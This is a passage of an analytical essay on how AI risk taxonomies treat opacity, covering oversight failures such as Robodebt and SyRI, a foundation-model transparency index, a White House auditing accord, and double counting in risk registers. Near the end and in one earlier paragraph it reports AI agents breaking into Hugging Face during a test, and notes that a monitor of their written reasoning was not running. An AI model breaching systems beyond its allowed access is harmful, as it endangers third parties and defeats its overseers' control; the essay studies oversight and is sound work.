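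If this is right, opacity adds no risk wherever testing is thorough. The experiments partly support this, since explanations added little to the AI's answer. But the argument applies only to opacity that comes from complexity. It doesn't justify a company keeping its test results secret, because outsiders then have no evidence of reliability either.

Knowing that a system is reliable in general also doesn't tell a doctor what to do when she disagrees with it about a particular patient. *A moving target in AI-assisted decision-making* (2025) argues that reliabilism can settle such disagreements only if the system is demonstrably more reliable than the experts, or the experts than the system, and describes such situations as rare and hard to establish. The claim that they are rare already looks out of date, since GPT-4 working alone beat every group of radiologists in the experiment by Spitzer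 and colleagues, and Vaccaro and colleagues found that AI outperformed people on decision tasks generally. Establishing such a difference still seems hard, because a lead on published cases with known answers may not carry over to a particular hospital.

Testing is least reliable when conditions change. A bank that tested its credit model during a boom knows little about how it will perform in a recession, and an update from the software company may make the old results irrelevant. New tests would eventually reveal the problem, but loans can take years to default. Someone who could see how the model works might notice in advance that it relies heavily on, for example, overtime pay, which tends to fall in a recession.

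A system can also change the conditions it learned from. London discusses a model that rated pneumonia patients with asthma as less likely to die than other pneumonia patients. The rating was correct because hospitals usually sent patients with asthma straight to intensive care. A hospital that used the model to decide who needed intensive care might have withheld the treatment that was keeping these patients alive. London argues that the model was accurate for one question and that nobody should use it for another without a new test. That is sensible, but somebody has to realise that the question has changed, and seeing how the model treats asthma is a good way to find out.

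In other cases the outcome never appears. The bank finds out which approved applicants repay, but not whether the woman it refused would have repaid. It could test its refusals by lending to a random sample of applicants it would normally refuse, but this would be expensive. Otherwise, it can measure its accuracy only on the people it accepted. Its loan officers are in the same position as the participants in Berger and colleagues' re-analysis who saw explanations but no results. Very rare disasters raise a similar problem, because a system can pass thousands of tests without encountering the situation that would make it fail.

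### A bigger risk or a less certain one

NIST says that inscrutable systems complicate risk measurement, which is different from saying that they increase risk. Suppose two banks each wrongly refuse 3% of creditworthy applicants. At one bank, auditors have full access to the model and estimate the rate at between 2% and 4%. At the other, they have only a brochure and a few sample decisions, so they estimate it at between 0% and 15%. Applicants at both banks face the same risk, because opacity made the second estimate much less precise but caused no additional refusals.

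Uncertainty starts to cause harm once somebody would have acted on a better estimate. If the regulator orders repairs whenever the error rate is clearly above one in a hundred, the first bank has to fix its model and the second doesn't. Next year's applicants at the second bank then face a higher risk than those at the first, by an amount that depends on how many errors the repairs would have removed. Uncertainty can also lead a regulator to assume the worst and ban the second bank's model, which leaves applicants worse off if the bank's loan officers make more errors than the model did.

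Whether opacity raises a risk depends on what people would have done with the missing information. A complex model may be no more dangerous than one that anybody can read if it has recent, published test results that cover the people it affects. A simple model can be more dangerous than either if its owner keeps the error rate secret.

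## Is opacity a failure of oversight?

If a bank keeps its model's error rate secret, nobody outside the bank can make it lower the rate. Calling opacity a failure of oversight emphasizes this effect on the people who are supposed to check a system. The best support for this view comes from safety engineering, which studies why accidents happen in settings such as aircraft, chemical plants and hospitals.

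### A controller without feedback

Nancy Leveson, an engineer at MIT, treats safety as a problem of control, most fully in her book *Engineering a Safer World* (2011). A controller, which may be a person, an organisation or a piece of software, tries to keep a process within safe limits. It needs a goal, a means of acting on the process, a model of how the process behaves, and feedback about its current state. When the feedback is missing, late or wrong, the controller's model stops matching reality. The controller may then do something that would be safe only if its model were correct.

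One of her examples is the Mars Polar Lander, a NASA spacecraft that crashed in 1999 even though no part had broken. Its sensors probably registered the jolt of the legs unfolding, and the software treated this as touchdown and shut off the engines about 40 metres above the ground.

Leveson applies the same idea to whole industries. A legislature sets rules for a regulator, the regulator constrains a company, and the company's managers constrain the people and machines doing the work. Instructions go down this chain and reports come back up. In the loan case, the regulator has a goal (fair lending) and can presumably order the bank to change its model. Opacity here is a break in the reporting channel. The regulator's only feedback is a score, a list of facts and a brochure, so it has no reason to think anything is wrong and leaves the model alone.

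The same account suggests that an overseer needs to measure a system's results but may not need to know how it produces them. Someone regulating a boiler needs a thermometer, but not a diagram of the burner. Similarly, a regulator might manage well with loan refusal and default rates for each postcode, even if nobody could trace how the model produced any individual score. Extensive documentation of the model's design might not help the regulator at all.

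### Holes that line up

James Reason, a British psychologist, distinguished active failures from latent conditions in *Human Error* (1990) and later work. Active failures are slips and mistakes by the people operating a system. Latent conditions are weaknesses that designers, managers and rule-makers left in the system earlier, and they can lie dormant for years. Reason pictured an organisation's defences as slices of Swiss cheese. An accident happens when the holes in the slices line up and let an error through.

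A bank that signs a contract with no right to inspect the model has created a latent condition. The missing clause has no effect until the model starts misreading incomes and the bank has no means of finding out. Reason described a similar problem in industry, where complex, heavily defended systems had become more opaque to the people who ran them, partly because a backup that compensates for a fault also keeps operators from noticing it.

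Opacity can also weaken several checks at once. Suppose the loan officer, the bank's analysts and the regulator each miss one wrongful refusal in ten. If their mistakes are independent, only one wrongful refusal in a thousand gets past all three. But if they all rely on the same brochure, and it omits a fault in the system, they all miss every wrongful refusal the fault causes. The same applies to any set of checks that draw on one source of information.

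Opacity's place in both theories proves little, because nearly every accident involves somebody who didn't know something. A better test is a case in which the system was easy to understand and oversight failed anyway.

### Dividing by 26

Vredenburgh's example of seasonal workers who received false debts comes from Robodebt, an Australian government scheme for recovering welfare overpayments. The scheme divided a person's annual income from tax records by the 26 fortnights in a year, then compared the result with the income the person had reported each fortnight while on benefits.

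A student might earn A$2,000 a fortnight for half the year, lose her job, and claim benefits for the other half, truthfully reporting no income while she claims. Robodebt would spread her A$26,000 over the whole year, count her as earning A$1,000 every fortnight, and bill her for benefits she had been entitled to. Before Robodebt, officials had done more to check such discrepancies themselves, for example by asking employers. Under the scheme, she would have to prove the average wrong, perhaps with payslips from years before.

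The scheme ran from 2015 until November 2019. When the Federal Court approved a settlement in 2021, it said the government had unlawfully claimed at least A\$1.76 billion from about 433,000 people and had collected about A\$751 million of it. In July 2023, a Royal Commission, a public inquiry with power to compel evidence, called Robodebt "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal". The commission heard from the mothers of two young men who had killed themselves after learning of their supposed debts.

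The method was simple enough to follow with a calculator, and many people understood it. The commission's report describes a series of missed opportunities. In late 2014, before the scheme began, lawyers in the Department of Social Services advised that averaging in this way did not comply with the law. The proposal that went to Cabinet gave no indication of this. In 2017 the Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about government, examined the scheme. The commission found that officials misled the Ombudsman's office. The Ombudsman's report suggested improvements but did not decide whether the scheme was lawful.

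That same year, members of the Administrative Appeals Tribunal began ruling in individual cases that an average could not by itself prove a debt. The department running the scheme neither appealed nor changed its method. The tribunal did not publish decisions at that level, so other people with the same complaint could not cite them. An outside law firm reached a similar view in 2018, in a draft that the Department of Social Services never asked it to finish. The government did not stop relying on averages alone until after its Solicitor-General had advised that they were not a lawful basis for a debt.

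Robodebt therefore shows that oversight can fail without a complex model. The case still involved opacity, because officials kept the damaging legal advice from people who needed it. They were hiding their own conduct, which no advance in interpretability would have revealed.

Disclosing the formula would not have been enough either. Journalists and campaigners had explained the averaging to the public by early 2017, and the scheme continued for almost three more years. Disclosure helped individuals dispute their debts, but the people with the power to stop the scheme either didn't know it was unlawful or didn't act on what they knew. The commission addressed both problems by recommending that the government open the rules and algorithms behind automated decisions to independent experts and consider giving a body the power to audit them.

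AI companies can also ignore warnings. Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* cites a New York Times report that OpenAI staff raised concerns about the security of its models months before the company's AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models, and that these concerns went unheeded. If that is right, OpenAI received the feedback but did not use it.

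### A model the court could not see

In the Netherlands, secrecy about a model prevented a court from checking it. The system, SyRI (System Risk Indication), combined government records on matters such as work, tax, benefits and debts to flag people who might be committing fraud. Civil liberties groups and others sued the state, and the District Court of The Hague ruled in February 2020.

The groups suspected that SyRI used deep learning on large amounts of data, while the state described something much simpler. The court could not determine which description was correct because the state had disclosed neither the risk model nor the indicators it used. The state defended this secrecy by arguing that people would change their behaviour if they knew what attracted suspicion. Without this information, the court also could not tell whether SyRI was unfair to the poor neighbourhoods where the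 government had used it.

The judges accepted that fighting fraud was a legitimate aim, but held that the legislation behind SyRI was not transparent or verifiable enough and breached the right to private life in the European Convention on Human Rights. They did not need to find that SyRI had wrongly flagged anybody.

The court could not see into the system and stopped it for that reason, so it would be odd to say that the court's oversight failed. The failure came earlier, in a law that let officials use the model without a thorough independent check beforehand. Australia's Ombudsman also lacked a full picture of Robodebt, but that scheme carried on. A lack of information therefore does not by itself determine whether oversight fails. Much depends on what the overseer does when information is missing, and on whether the operator must show that the system is sound or everyone else must show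 that it isn't.

### What companies know and don't publish

Burrell's distinction between secrecy and complexity is hard for outsiders to apply, as the dispute over SyRI shows. One way to separate the two is to ask for facts that a developer must know or could easily find out. Wan, Klyman and colleagues (2025) do this in *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, which covers developers of foundation models, the large general-purpose models behind chatbots and image generators. The latest edition, published in December 2025, has 100 indicators worth one point each: 34 on the resources that went into a model, 30 on the model itself and its release, and 36 on how people use it and how the company responds. Typical indicators ask for how much data the company used, what the model cost and who tested it for risks. Hardly any concern the inner workings that puzzle engineers.

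Seven companies prepared their own reports, and the researchers compiled the other six from public sources with help from an AI agent. Two researchers scored each item independently and agreed 89% of the time. The companies could then respond, which raised their scores by almost ten points on average.

The 13 companies averaged 41 points out of 100. IBM scored 95, the highest in the index's three editions, followed by the enterprise AI company Writer with 72. Google scored 41, OpenAI 35 and Meta 31, while xAI and the image company Midjourney tied for last with 14. IBM earned every available point for disclosing the resources behind its model, while Midjourney and the French company Mistral earned none. Complexity can't explain that gap, but IBM may have had fewer valuable secrets to protect, because its model was fairly small, at an estimated cost of $10 million.

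The companies' own reasons also suggest secrecy. For 27 indicators, Anthropic's entry is the same statement that the information is proprietary. Google cites trade secrets and the risk that somebody could reverse-engineer its models. OpenAI named its computing provider in 2024 but not in 2025, although it must still have known who the provider was. Ritchie (2026), in *AI leaders say they want to be transparent*, makes the same point about the computing power used to train each model, which the companies already know and could publish immediately.

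Some gaps arise instead because no one passes the information on. IBM and Writer, for example, say they lack information about how intensively their business customers use their models. Leveson's account covers this case better than Burrell's does, because the facts are not hard to understand and no one is necessarily hiding them.

The average score fell from 58 in 2024, but most of the drop probably comes from changes in the index. Only nine of the 100 indicators stayed the same, Wan and colleagues deliberately made several others stricter, and the four companies new to the index all scored below average. Judging by the published changes for the nine companies scored in both years, their average fell by only five or six points, though IBM rose 31 points and Mistral fell 37. The drop in cooperation is clearer. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) reports that 30%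 of the companies the team contacted agreed to submit a report, down from 74% the year before.

The results most relevant to oversight concern safety testing. Twelve of the 13 companies published tests of what their models could do, but only four tested for risks before release and published the results at release. Five named the outside parties they had hired to evaluate risks. Only IBM gave outsiders what they would need to repeat its risk tests. The index measures what the public can see, so a regulator with private access might know much more.

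No comparable index exists for complexity. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) notes that there is no standardised data for tracking explainability over time. We can therefore tell roughly how secretive the companies are, but not whether their models are getting harder to understand.

### Auditors by 31 December

Opacity can affect an overseer's methods as well as the systems it oversees. In May, Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) reported that Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI had agreed to let the US government test their most capable models. But by August, according to Nolan (2026), the White House was keeping its framework for evaluating models private, which annoyed smaller companies that could not see the rules.

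On 29 September, the White House announced an agreement with Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, which owns xAI. The companies promised to monitor their models, set up internal controls, bring in outside assessors and have an independent board committee review the results. Duball reports that the White House announced no means of enforcement, though President Trump called the agreement "morally binding". Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the agreement as an instruction to companies to police themselves.

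The accord had no dates until December. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, lists the ones the companies have now accepted:

| What each company has agreed to do | Deadline |
|---|---|
| Set up an in-house team to watch over the safety of its models | 31 December 2026 |
| Engage an auditor from outside the company | 31 December 2026 |
| Announce a plan and timetable for technical safety controls | 31 December 2026 |
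| Adopt minimum internal standards for those controls | 31 January 2027 |
| Try to convene independent board members to check that it is keeping to the accord | 31 January 2027 |

The controls are meant partly to stop models from accessing computer systems "in unexpected ways", according to a Reuters story in The Jerusalem Post, *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. Stan points out that the auditors have no deadline for finishing.

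The dates also don't settle what an auditor may see. An auditor with access to a model, its test results and the staff who ran the tests could check far more than one who gets only a summary. Under the EU AI Act, the AI Office can demand access to a general-purpose model, including its source code, whereas an auditor under the accord will presumably get whatever its contract allows. The companies' past practice offers little guidance, because only Amazon and IBM disclosed in the transparency index whether they gave selected outsiders special access to their models.

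In *Schellman CEO*, Desai (2026) argues that the accord also fails to define who is qualified to carry out an assessment, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. A company could hire the firm that helped design its controls, or agree a scope so narrow that it excludes the main risks. Desai runs a firm that sells AI assessments and would gain from stricter rules, but the gaps she describes are real. The government's own checkers have a similar problem with independence. According to PBS News' *AP sources* (2026), published in November, staff at the Commerce Department's AI safety centre, which is supposed to be independent, were reporting informally to a White House office.

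Trump defended self-policing partly by appealing to complexity. Duball quotes him as saying it was "very hard to have somebody to come out and get into these models". Their inner workings are hard to examine, but an auditor would probably start with test results, incident records and who approved a release. A competent outsider can understand all of this information if the company shares it.

### Whose failure is it?

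Opacity counts as a failure of oversight only where somebody had a duty to check. The accord is a borderline case because a company that hires no auditor by 31 December will have broken a promise, but no regulator will have neglected a duty to enforce it. Leveson would still find a fault, because she treats a missing controller as a defect in the system. Her approach is useful for designing institutions but less useful for holding anyone to account, since nobody in particular may be responsible for the defect.

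The label can also move blame from the party that keeps the secret to the party that fails to uncover it. In the loan case, the regulator wrote a weak letter, but the software company could have solved much of the problem by answering a stronger one. The company would benefit if the regulator took the blame. In Robodebt, it would be unfair to blame the Ombudsman as much as the officials who misled the office. Leveson's chain of control partly answers this objection, because it treats managers as controllers who owe accurate reports to the level above them. On that reading, a developer that withholds its test results from a regulator has itself failed in oversight. But the argument has legal force only where the law requires those reports, and it doesn't cover a company that keeps quiet because nobody has asked.

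Opacity caused by a model's complexity is the hardest kind to call a failure of oversight. We can't reasonably blame a regulator for failing to understand what nobody understands, but we can ask why it allowed the model into use and what other evidence it requested. If comparing refusals across postcodes would have exposed a fault and the regulator never asked for the comparison, that is a failure of oversight, however complex the model is. If no available test would have exposed the fault, a regulator that allowed the model took a risk. It may have had good reasons, for example that loan officers make more mistakes than the model does.

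## Does mixing causes and harms distort priorities or count losses twice?

A bank managing its AI risks usually keeps a risk register, which lists each risk with a score and a control. If the register already has rows for wrong refusals and discrimination, somebody may well suggest adding one for opacity, because it makes both harder to catch. But the row for wrong refusals already includes the money that applicants lose when nobody catches the mistake, so anyone who adds up the rows will count that money twice.

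The arithmetic of this mistake is simple, but it is much harder to find out how often people make it and whether it changes what they do.

### Two complaints about mixed lists

In an appendix to their catalogue, Gipiškis and colleagues object that the MIT repository's two taxonomies "are not cleanly separated by cause and effect", because some categories in the Domain Taxonomy can also be causes. Their example is the domain on AI system safety, failures and limitations, which includes lack of transparency.

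They propose a stricter division into two taxonomies. One covers only harms, including direct results of using AI, such as fraud and discrimination, and side effects, such as the energy it consumes. The other sorts risk sources by questions such as who triggers the risk, whether they do so on purpose, and whether one component fails or several working components interact badly. Opacity isn't a category in either taxonomy and comes up only in a remark that a lack of transparency can make it hard to tell which technical failure is behind a risk. In AIAAIC's taxonomy of harms, opacity likewise appears as an obstacle to compiling the list.

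Even the harms-only taxonomy isn't entirely about harms. It lists automated decision-making as an example of an operational harm, though many automated decisions hurt nobody, and it includes autonomous weapons, which are a means of causing harm rather than a harm itself. Gipiškis and colleagues seem untroubled by such inconsistencies. They conclude that there is no obvious best way to arrange risk sources and that completeness matters more than organisation. That is reasonable for a catalogue meant partly as a checklist, since an engineer who comes across opacity twice loses only a few minutes.

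Pownall and Kanayama are more worried about the consequences of confusing risks with harms, which they argue may lead to misguided laws and to companies neglecting damage that is already happening. They also think that talking about risk helps companies avoid accountability, because a risk sounds speculative. Besides Microsoft's "inadequate fail-safes", their examples of the confusion include a 2023 paper by Andrew Critch and Stuart Russell that counts security breaches as harms. They also complain that the International AI Safety Report, a scientific review prepared for the 2025 AI summit in Paris, described the taxonomy of harms from AIAAIC, which Pownall founded, as a taxonomy of hazards.

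Calling a missing fail-safe or a security breach a harm presumably draws more attention to a cause, whereas calling a harm a hazard suggests it might never happen. Only the second mistake would help a company ignore its victims. Listing opacity as a harm also treats a cause as a harm, so the danger is that it takes attention away from damage such as discrimination, or that people count the same damage under both headings. Pownall and Kanayama give no data on whether either mistake has changed a law or a company's spending.

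Slattery and colleagues filed each risk in the MIT repository once, as its source presented it, and say that they could not capture likelihood, severity or interactions between risks. They did not design the repository for adding up losses, and it records no losses that could be counted twice. Double counting becomes possible when someone assigns a loss figure to each of its headings. The missing interactions are particularly important for opacity, which does most of its damage in combination with other faults.

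### One loss in two rows

Suppose the bank's model makes two kinds of bad refusal. It misreads some applicants' finances, which would cost them €500,000 a year if nobody caught the errors. It also marks some applicants down for postcodes that track race, which would cost them another €200,000. Reviewers check each refusal before the letter goes out. They catch 20% of each kind while the model is opaque, and would catch 60% if they could examine it. These figures are invented.

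| Yearly loss to applicants | Nobody catches anything | Opaque model, 20% caught | Model reviewers can examine, 60% caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misread finances | €500,000 | €400,000 | €200,000 |
| Discrimination | €200,000 | €160,000 | €80,000 |
| Total | €700,000 | €560,000 | €280,000 |

Opacity costs the applicants €280,000 a year, the difference between the last two totals. The bank ought to know this figure, but it would be a mistake to enter it in the register as a third row, below €400,000 for misread finances and €160,000 for discrimination. The register would then total €840,000, although applicants lose only €560,000.

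A careful risk manager might notice the double counting and delete the row for opacity. That would correct the total, but the register would then present the two remaining problems as unrelated, each with its own control, such as better income records for one and a rule about postcodes for the other. It would not show that one change, using a model that reviewers can examine, would halve the entire loss.

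The manager could instead keep the row for opacity and shrink the others, recording €200,000 for misread finances, €80,000 for discrimination and €280,000 for opacity. The total would be correct and opacity would stay visible, but the table would understate by half what discrimination costs the applicants, and a regulator responsible for discrimination could reasonably object.

The same losses can also be attributed to other causes. Suppose the bank could prevent half of all its bad refusals by cleaning up its data. With the opaque model, that would also save €280,000. If the bank made both repairs, applicants would still lose €140,000, even though the separate savings add up to the full €560,000 loss. Clean data would cut the potential loss from €700,000 to €350,000, and reviewers would catch 60% of that, so each repair reduces only the loss that the other leaves. If the bank found a third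 repair that would also save €280,000 by itself, the separate savings would add up to more than the whole loss.

Epidemiologists have the same difficulty with diseases that have several causes. The share of lung cancers due to smoking and the share due to asbestos can add up to more than 100%, because some cases required both exposures and are counted in both shares.

Some losses do belong in a row for opacity. An applicant the bank was right to refuse may spend months paying off the wrong debt because the bank couldn't tell her what mattered. That loss appears in neither of the other rows, so if such cases cost €30,000 a year, the register should have an opacity row for that amount. A fine for failing to explain decisions is also a separate loss, though the bank bears it rather than the applicants.

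The size of the double count depends on how much transparency helps reviewers catch errors. In the experiments on explanations, the gains were mostly small, so assuming a rise from 20% to 60% is generous. If examining the model raised the share of errors caught only to 25%, opacity would cost €35,000 a year, and the double count would shrink to that amount. A real bank would struggle to estimate either percentage, because it has no record of the errors that nobody caught.

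### A separate score for detection

Failure mode and effects analysis, an engineering method, accounts for poor detection without listing it as a separate risk. The method grew out of a US military procedure from 1949 and is now routine in car manufacturing. A team lists the ways a product could fail and gives each one three scores from 1 to 10. Severity measures how bad the effect would be, occurrence measures how often the failure happens, and detection measures how likely existing checks are to miss it. A detection score of 10 means the failure is almost impossible to catch. Traditionally, the team multiplies the three scores to get a "risk priority number" between 1 and 1,000.

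The bank might score a discriminatory refusal 8 for severity and 3 for occurrence, and a misread income 5 for both. If the opaque model gets a detection score of 8 in each row, the risk priority numbers are 192 and 200. A model that reviewers can examine might get a 4, lowering the numbers to 96 and 100. Opacity appears as high detection scores in every row, so the bank can easily see that one repair would improve them all.

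However, multiplying the scores has a well-known flaw, because it treats ranks as quantities. A detection score of 8 is worse than a 4 but not necessarily twice as bad. The numbers in the bank's example halved only because of the scores chosen for it.

Multiplying the scores also gives very different failures the same result. A failure that kills people (10) but is rare (2) and easy to catch (2) gets 40, and so does a minor nuisance with scores of 2, 4 and 5. The 1,000 possible combinations of scores produce only 120 different results, with none between 900 and 1,000. If a company requires action on everything above a certain number, a team can avoid the work by lowering one score by a point.

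In 2019 the American and German car industries published a joint handbook that stopped multiplying the scores into a single number. Instead, it uses a table that gives each combination of scores a high, medium or low priority, with most weight on severity. Teams still score detection separately.

Even a separate detection score doesn't fully prevent double counting. Opacity can make faults more common, because engineers find them harder to fix, and more severe, because they go unnoticed for longer. A team could reasonably raise all three scores for these reasons, but it could also raise them out of one vague worry about black boxes, and multiplying the scores would then count that worry three times in a single row. The method also starts from failures, so it has no obvious place for the applicant who was correctly refused without an explanation, unless the team lists the missing explanation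 as a failure.

### What a count of entries measures

The MIT repository counts risks but gives no figures for losses, and readers may take the counts as a guide to priorities. Slattery and colleagues partly encourage this by suggesting that regulators could use the Causal Taxonomy to target interventions, with training requirements for risks attributed to human decisions and technical standards for those attributed to AI systems. They also give the percentage of risks in each group. But when they discuss how many risks arise before and after deployment, they say that the appropriate distribution would depend on evidence about frequency and severity that is beyond the scope of their review. The same caution surely applies to the split between risks attributed to humans and those attributed to AI systems.

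A subject's share of entries measures how much people have written about it and how finely they divided it. If MIT's coders had put all of the roughly ten opacity entries from IBM's atlas in the transparency subdomain, IBM alone would account for about a quarter of it. If IBM had covered the same ground in one entry, the subdomain would have fewer entries, but IBM's models would be just as opaque.

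Counting incidents avoids that problem because only events that have happened are listed. The AI Incident Database sorts incidents under MIT's headings using an automatic method developed by Simon Mylius, who later took part in MIT's expert survey on AI risks. By the database's totals, 988 incidents have been classified, and the results look quite different from the repository's.

| | Catalogued risks (Slattery and colleagues) | Incidents (AI Incident Database) |
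|---|---|---|
| Attributed to AI systems | 42% | 71% |
| Attributed to humans | 38% | 28% |
| Before deployment | 13% | 2% |
| After deployment | 62% | 97% |
| Lack of transparency or interpretability | 3% | Under 1% |

A regulator who divided a budget according to the catalogue would spend about as much on human decisions as on AI systems, while one who followed the incidents would spend more than twice as much on AI systems. Neither budget would be based on how much damage each cause does. The difference in timing between the catalogue and the incidents is also mostly a matter of definition, since a system that nobody uses yet has few chances to cause an incident.

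The figure for transparency is an upper limit. The domain on system safety and failures has 261 incidents, and 253 of them fall under lack of capability or robustness, which leaves at most eight for opacity and three other subdomains combined. That limit, about 0.8%, is close to the 0.6% that Li and colleagues found, but some of their cases came from the same database, so the two results aren't independent.

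The sorting method also keeps the count of opacity incidents low, because it appears to give each incident one main heading. In the loan example, the misread incomes would go under lack of capability and the postcode cases under discrimination. Opacity would get no incidents, although it accounts for half of the loss. The bank's register counted the cost of opacity twice, but a list of incidents can leave it out.

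### Asking experts instead

Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, collected the estimates of likelihood and severity that the repository lacks. They surveyed 272 experts in three rounds between September and November 2025, and showed them one another's anonymous answers and reasons between rounds. The experts rated MIT's 24 subdomains, each covering only those they knew about. For each risk, they divided 100 points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, according to how likely each level was over the next five years. A catastrophe could mean more than a million deaths or at least $100 billion in losses. If organisations and governments take no extra precautions, these five risks came out as the most severe:

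| Risk | Average severity out of 5 | Chance of catastrophe by 2030 |
|---|---|---|
| AI with dangerous capabilities | 3.49 | 21.5% |
| Competitive dynamics | 3.49 | 16.6% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 3.49 | 21.0% |
| Power centralisation | 3.47 | 18.0% |
| False information | 3.44 | 12.8% |

"Competitive dynamics" means that companies or states race each other and release unsafe systems as a result. It is a cause, yet it ties with the weapons it might help to produce. One of the experts described competitive dynamics as "upstream" of many other risks, and another called multi-agent risks "more a catalyst of other risks" than a risk in themselves.

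If a company racing a rival releases a model with dangerous biological capabilities, and somebody uses it to make a weapon, that single catastrophe belongs in all of the first three rows of the table. Adding the three rows' probabilities gives 59%, which would be right only if no catastrophe belonged in more than one row. If the three rows always described the same events, their combined probability would be about 22%.

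The same problem affects the survey's best-known result. The first finding in the MIT AI Risk Repository's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, a summary for a wider audience, is that 18 of the 24 risks have at least a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe. A reader who treated these risks as independent would conclude that at least one catastrophe was about 85% likely by 2030. Saeri and colleagues warn against this kind of inference. They did not estimate the joint probability, and they think catastrophic outcomes are probably correlated.

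They also admit that some risks overlap and that their taxonomy "forced distinct labels" on them. But in the supplement, they say they chose MIT's categories partly because these were designed to be mutually exclusive, so that experts could rate clearly distinct risks. Slattery and colleagues, however, say the domains are not mutually exclusive. The disagreement is a little surprising because the survey's entire core team had worked on the repository.

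Ranking risks doesn't require adding them up, but using the ranking to allocate resources might. Saeri and colleagues describe the ISO standard on risk management as advising organisations to allocate effort in proportion to expected harm. If a government did this with MIT's list, it would fund prevention of the bioweapon under three headings, but prevention of an equally likely disaster under only one. Slowing the race might still be an excellent use of the money, but that depends on how much harm it would prevent and at what cost, neither of which the survey covered.

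The survey question made opacity hard to score, because the experts had to estimate how likely each level of harm was "to occur from" each risk. The scale published by MIT FutureTech, the research group behind the survey, has ten areas of harm, from physical injury to loss of privacy, and opacity is not one of them. An expert who believes in a right to an explanation could have scored opacity under human and civil rights. Otherwise, the experts could score it only by the damage it leads to, and most of that damage is already listed under other risks.

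The surveyed experts disagreed about how to rate opacity. One wrote that its negative effects were "better captured by follow-on risks" and gave it a low chance of harm. Another blamed black boxes for deaths, including deaths from misdiagnosis. Both readings are sensible. The first expert was estimating how much harm opacity adds beyond the other risks on the list, while the second was estimating how much harm it helps to cause. For the loan applicants harmed by bad refusals, the first estimate would be zero and the second €280,000. The survey averaged these two kinds of estimate together.

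At least some of the panel must have used the broader reading. Even assuming practical precautions were taken, the experts on average gave every risk on the list, including opacity, at least a 5% chance of causing a catastrophe. It is hard to see how opacity could kill a million people without something else on the list, such as an unreliable system or a weapon. Much of the probability assigned to opacity is therefore probably counted under other risks too.

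The survey also asked every expert to choose up to three risks that worried them most, and here overlap could have the opposite effect. An expert who fears that a race will lead to AI weapons might choose weapons and leave out the race. Weapons and cyberattacks came first, chosen by 27% of the experts. Competitive dynamics didn't make the top five, despite tying for the highest severity.

Vote-splitting is only one possible explanation. Experts in each subject scored its severity, and 68 people claimed expertise in competitive dynamics, whereas all 272 could choose their main concerns. Saeri and colleagues suggest that people may find risks outside their own field more salient, or have concerns that the severity scale doesn't capture. But if overlap does split votes, the mixed list could overstate a cause's importance in one question and understate it in another.

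### Would a tidier list change anyone's decisions?

Counts and rankings can guide priorities only if different people sort the same risks in roughly the same way. A single reviewer usually coded each risk in the MIT repository, and Slattery and colleagues say they haven't formally tested whether independent users would apply the categories reliably. Rao and colleagues' comparison with GPT-4o covered only the seven broad domains, not subdomains such as transparency. Small disagreements matter more for a small category. If coders moved one in every hundred of the other risks into the transparency subdomain, it would grow by about a third.

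None of this work measures whether mixing causes and harms changes people's priorities. Gipiškis and colleagues point out that the categories overlap, and Pownall and Kanayama argue that confusion does damage, but none of them, nor the MIT teams, tested how people use a mixed list. The argument that mixing distorts decisions rests on logic and worked examples like the bank's register.

Researchers could test this by describing the same bank to a few hundred risk managers, giving each a fixed budget, and randomly assigning them either the register with the extra row for opacity or one that lists losses and causes separately. If the two groups spent the budget differently, the researchers could work out how much the applicants would lose under each choice. If they spent it the same way, the managers may have corrected for the overlap themselves, as the expert who marked opacity down tried to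 do.

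## Does the label lead to the right remedy, and would a different classification help?

A bank can choose the wrong remedy even if its risk register adds up correctly. A manager who reads "lack of transparency" in the register will tend to try to make something more transparent, but can't tell from the phrase what should be clearer, or to whom. Burrell's division of opacity into secrecy, complexity and readers' lack of expertise is a better guide, because a measure that ends secrecy does little about the other two.

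### Which remedy for which opacity?

If the software company is keeping its model secret, the bank needs disclosure or the right to send in an auditor. A better tool for examining models would not help, because the bank has no access to the model's internals. Gipiškis and colleagues warn that auditors with close ties to a developer may have a conflict of interest. One measure they list against this is to give early access to outside auditors whom the developer did not choose. They also expect clearer results from an audit with precise goals, so a contract that lets the bank compare the model's refusals across postcodes is probably more useful than one that grants "reasonable audit rights".

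If even the company's own engineers cannot follow the model, the bank can wait for better tools or switch to a model simple enough to understand. A simple model need not be less accurate. In 2018 the credit-scoring company FICO challenged researchers to produce an explainable model of credit risk. Chen, Lin, Rudin and colleagues responded in *An Interpretable Model with Globally Consistent Explanations for Credit Risk* with a model that adds up scores on recognisable subjects, such as missed payments. They reported that it was as accurate as other neural networks. The result comes from one dataset, and nobody has a simple substitute for a large language model, but a bank that lends on the basis of a few dozen facts could try a simple model.

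If a loan officer cannot read the technical file, an explanation written for her might replace training or expert help. In trials, though, explanations improved people's decisions only slightly. The applicant needs no training to use a letter explaining what would have changed the result.

| Why someone cannot understand the system | What could help | What would leave the problem in place |
|---|---|---|
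| The company withholds information | Disclosure, or access for an auditor | A better interpretability tool that outsiders cannot run on the model |
| The model is too complex for anyone to follow | A simpler model, or tools that show how it works | Publishing the code |
| The reader lacks expertise | Training, expert help or an explanation written for that reader | A longer technical file |
| Nobody looks at the information | Making somebody responsible for looking | More information |

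The last row is not one of Burrell's kinds, but it matters in practice. In July, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a cybersecurity test. According to OpenAI's report on the breach, quoted in *Unread, Not Unreadable* (Henry, 2026), the company's current system for monitoring the agents' written reasoning would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach, but the system wasn't running at the time. If that is right, OpenAI could have caught the agents without any advance in interpretability.

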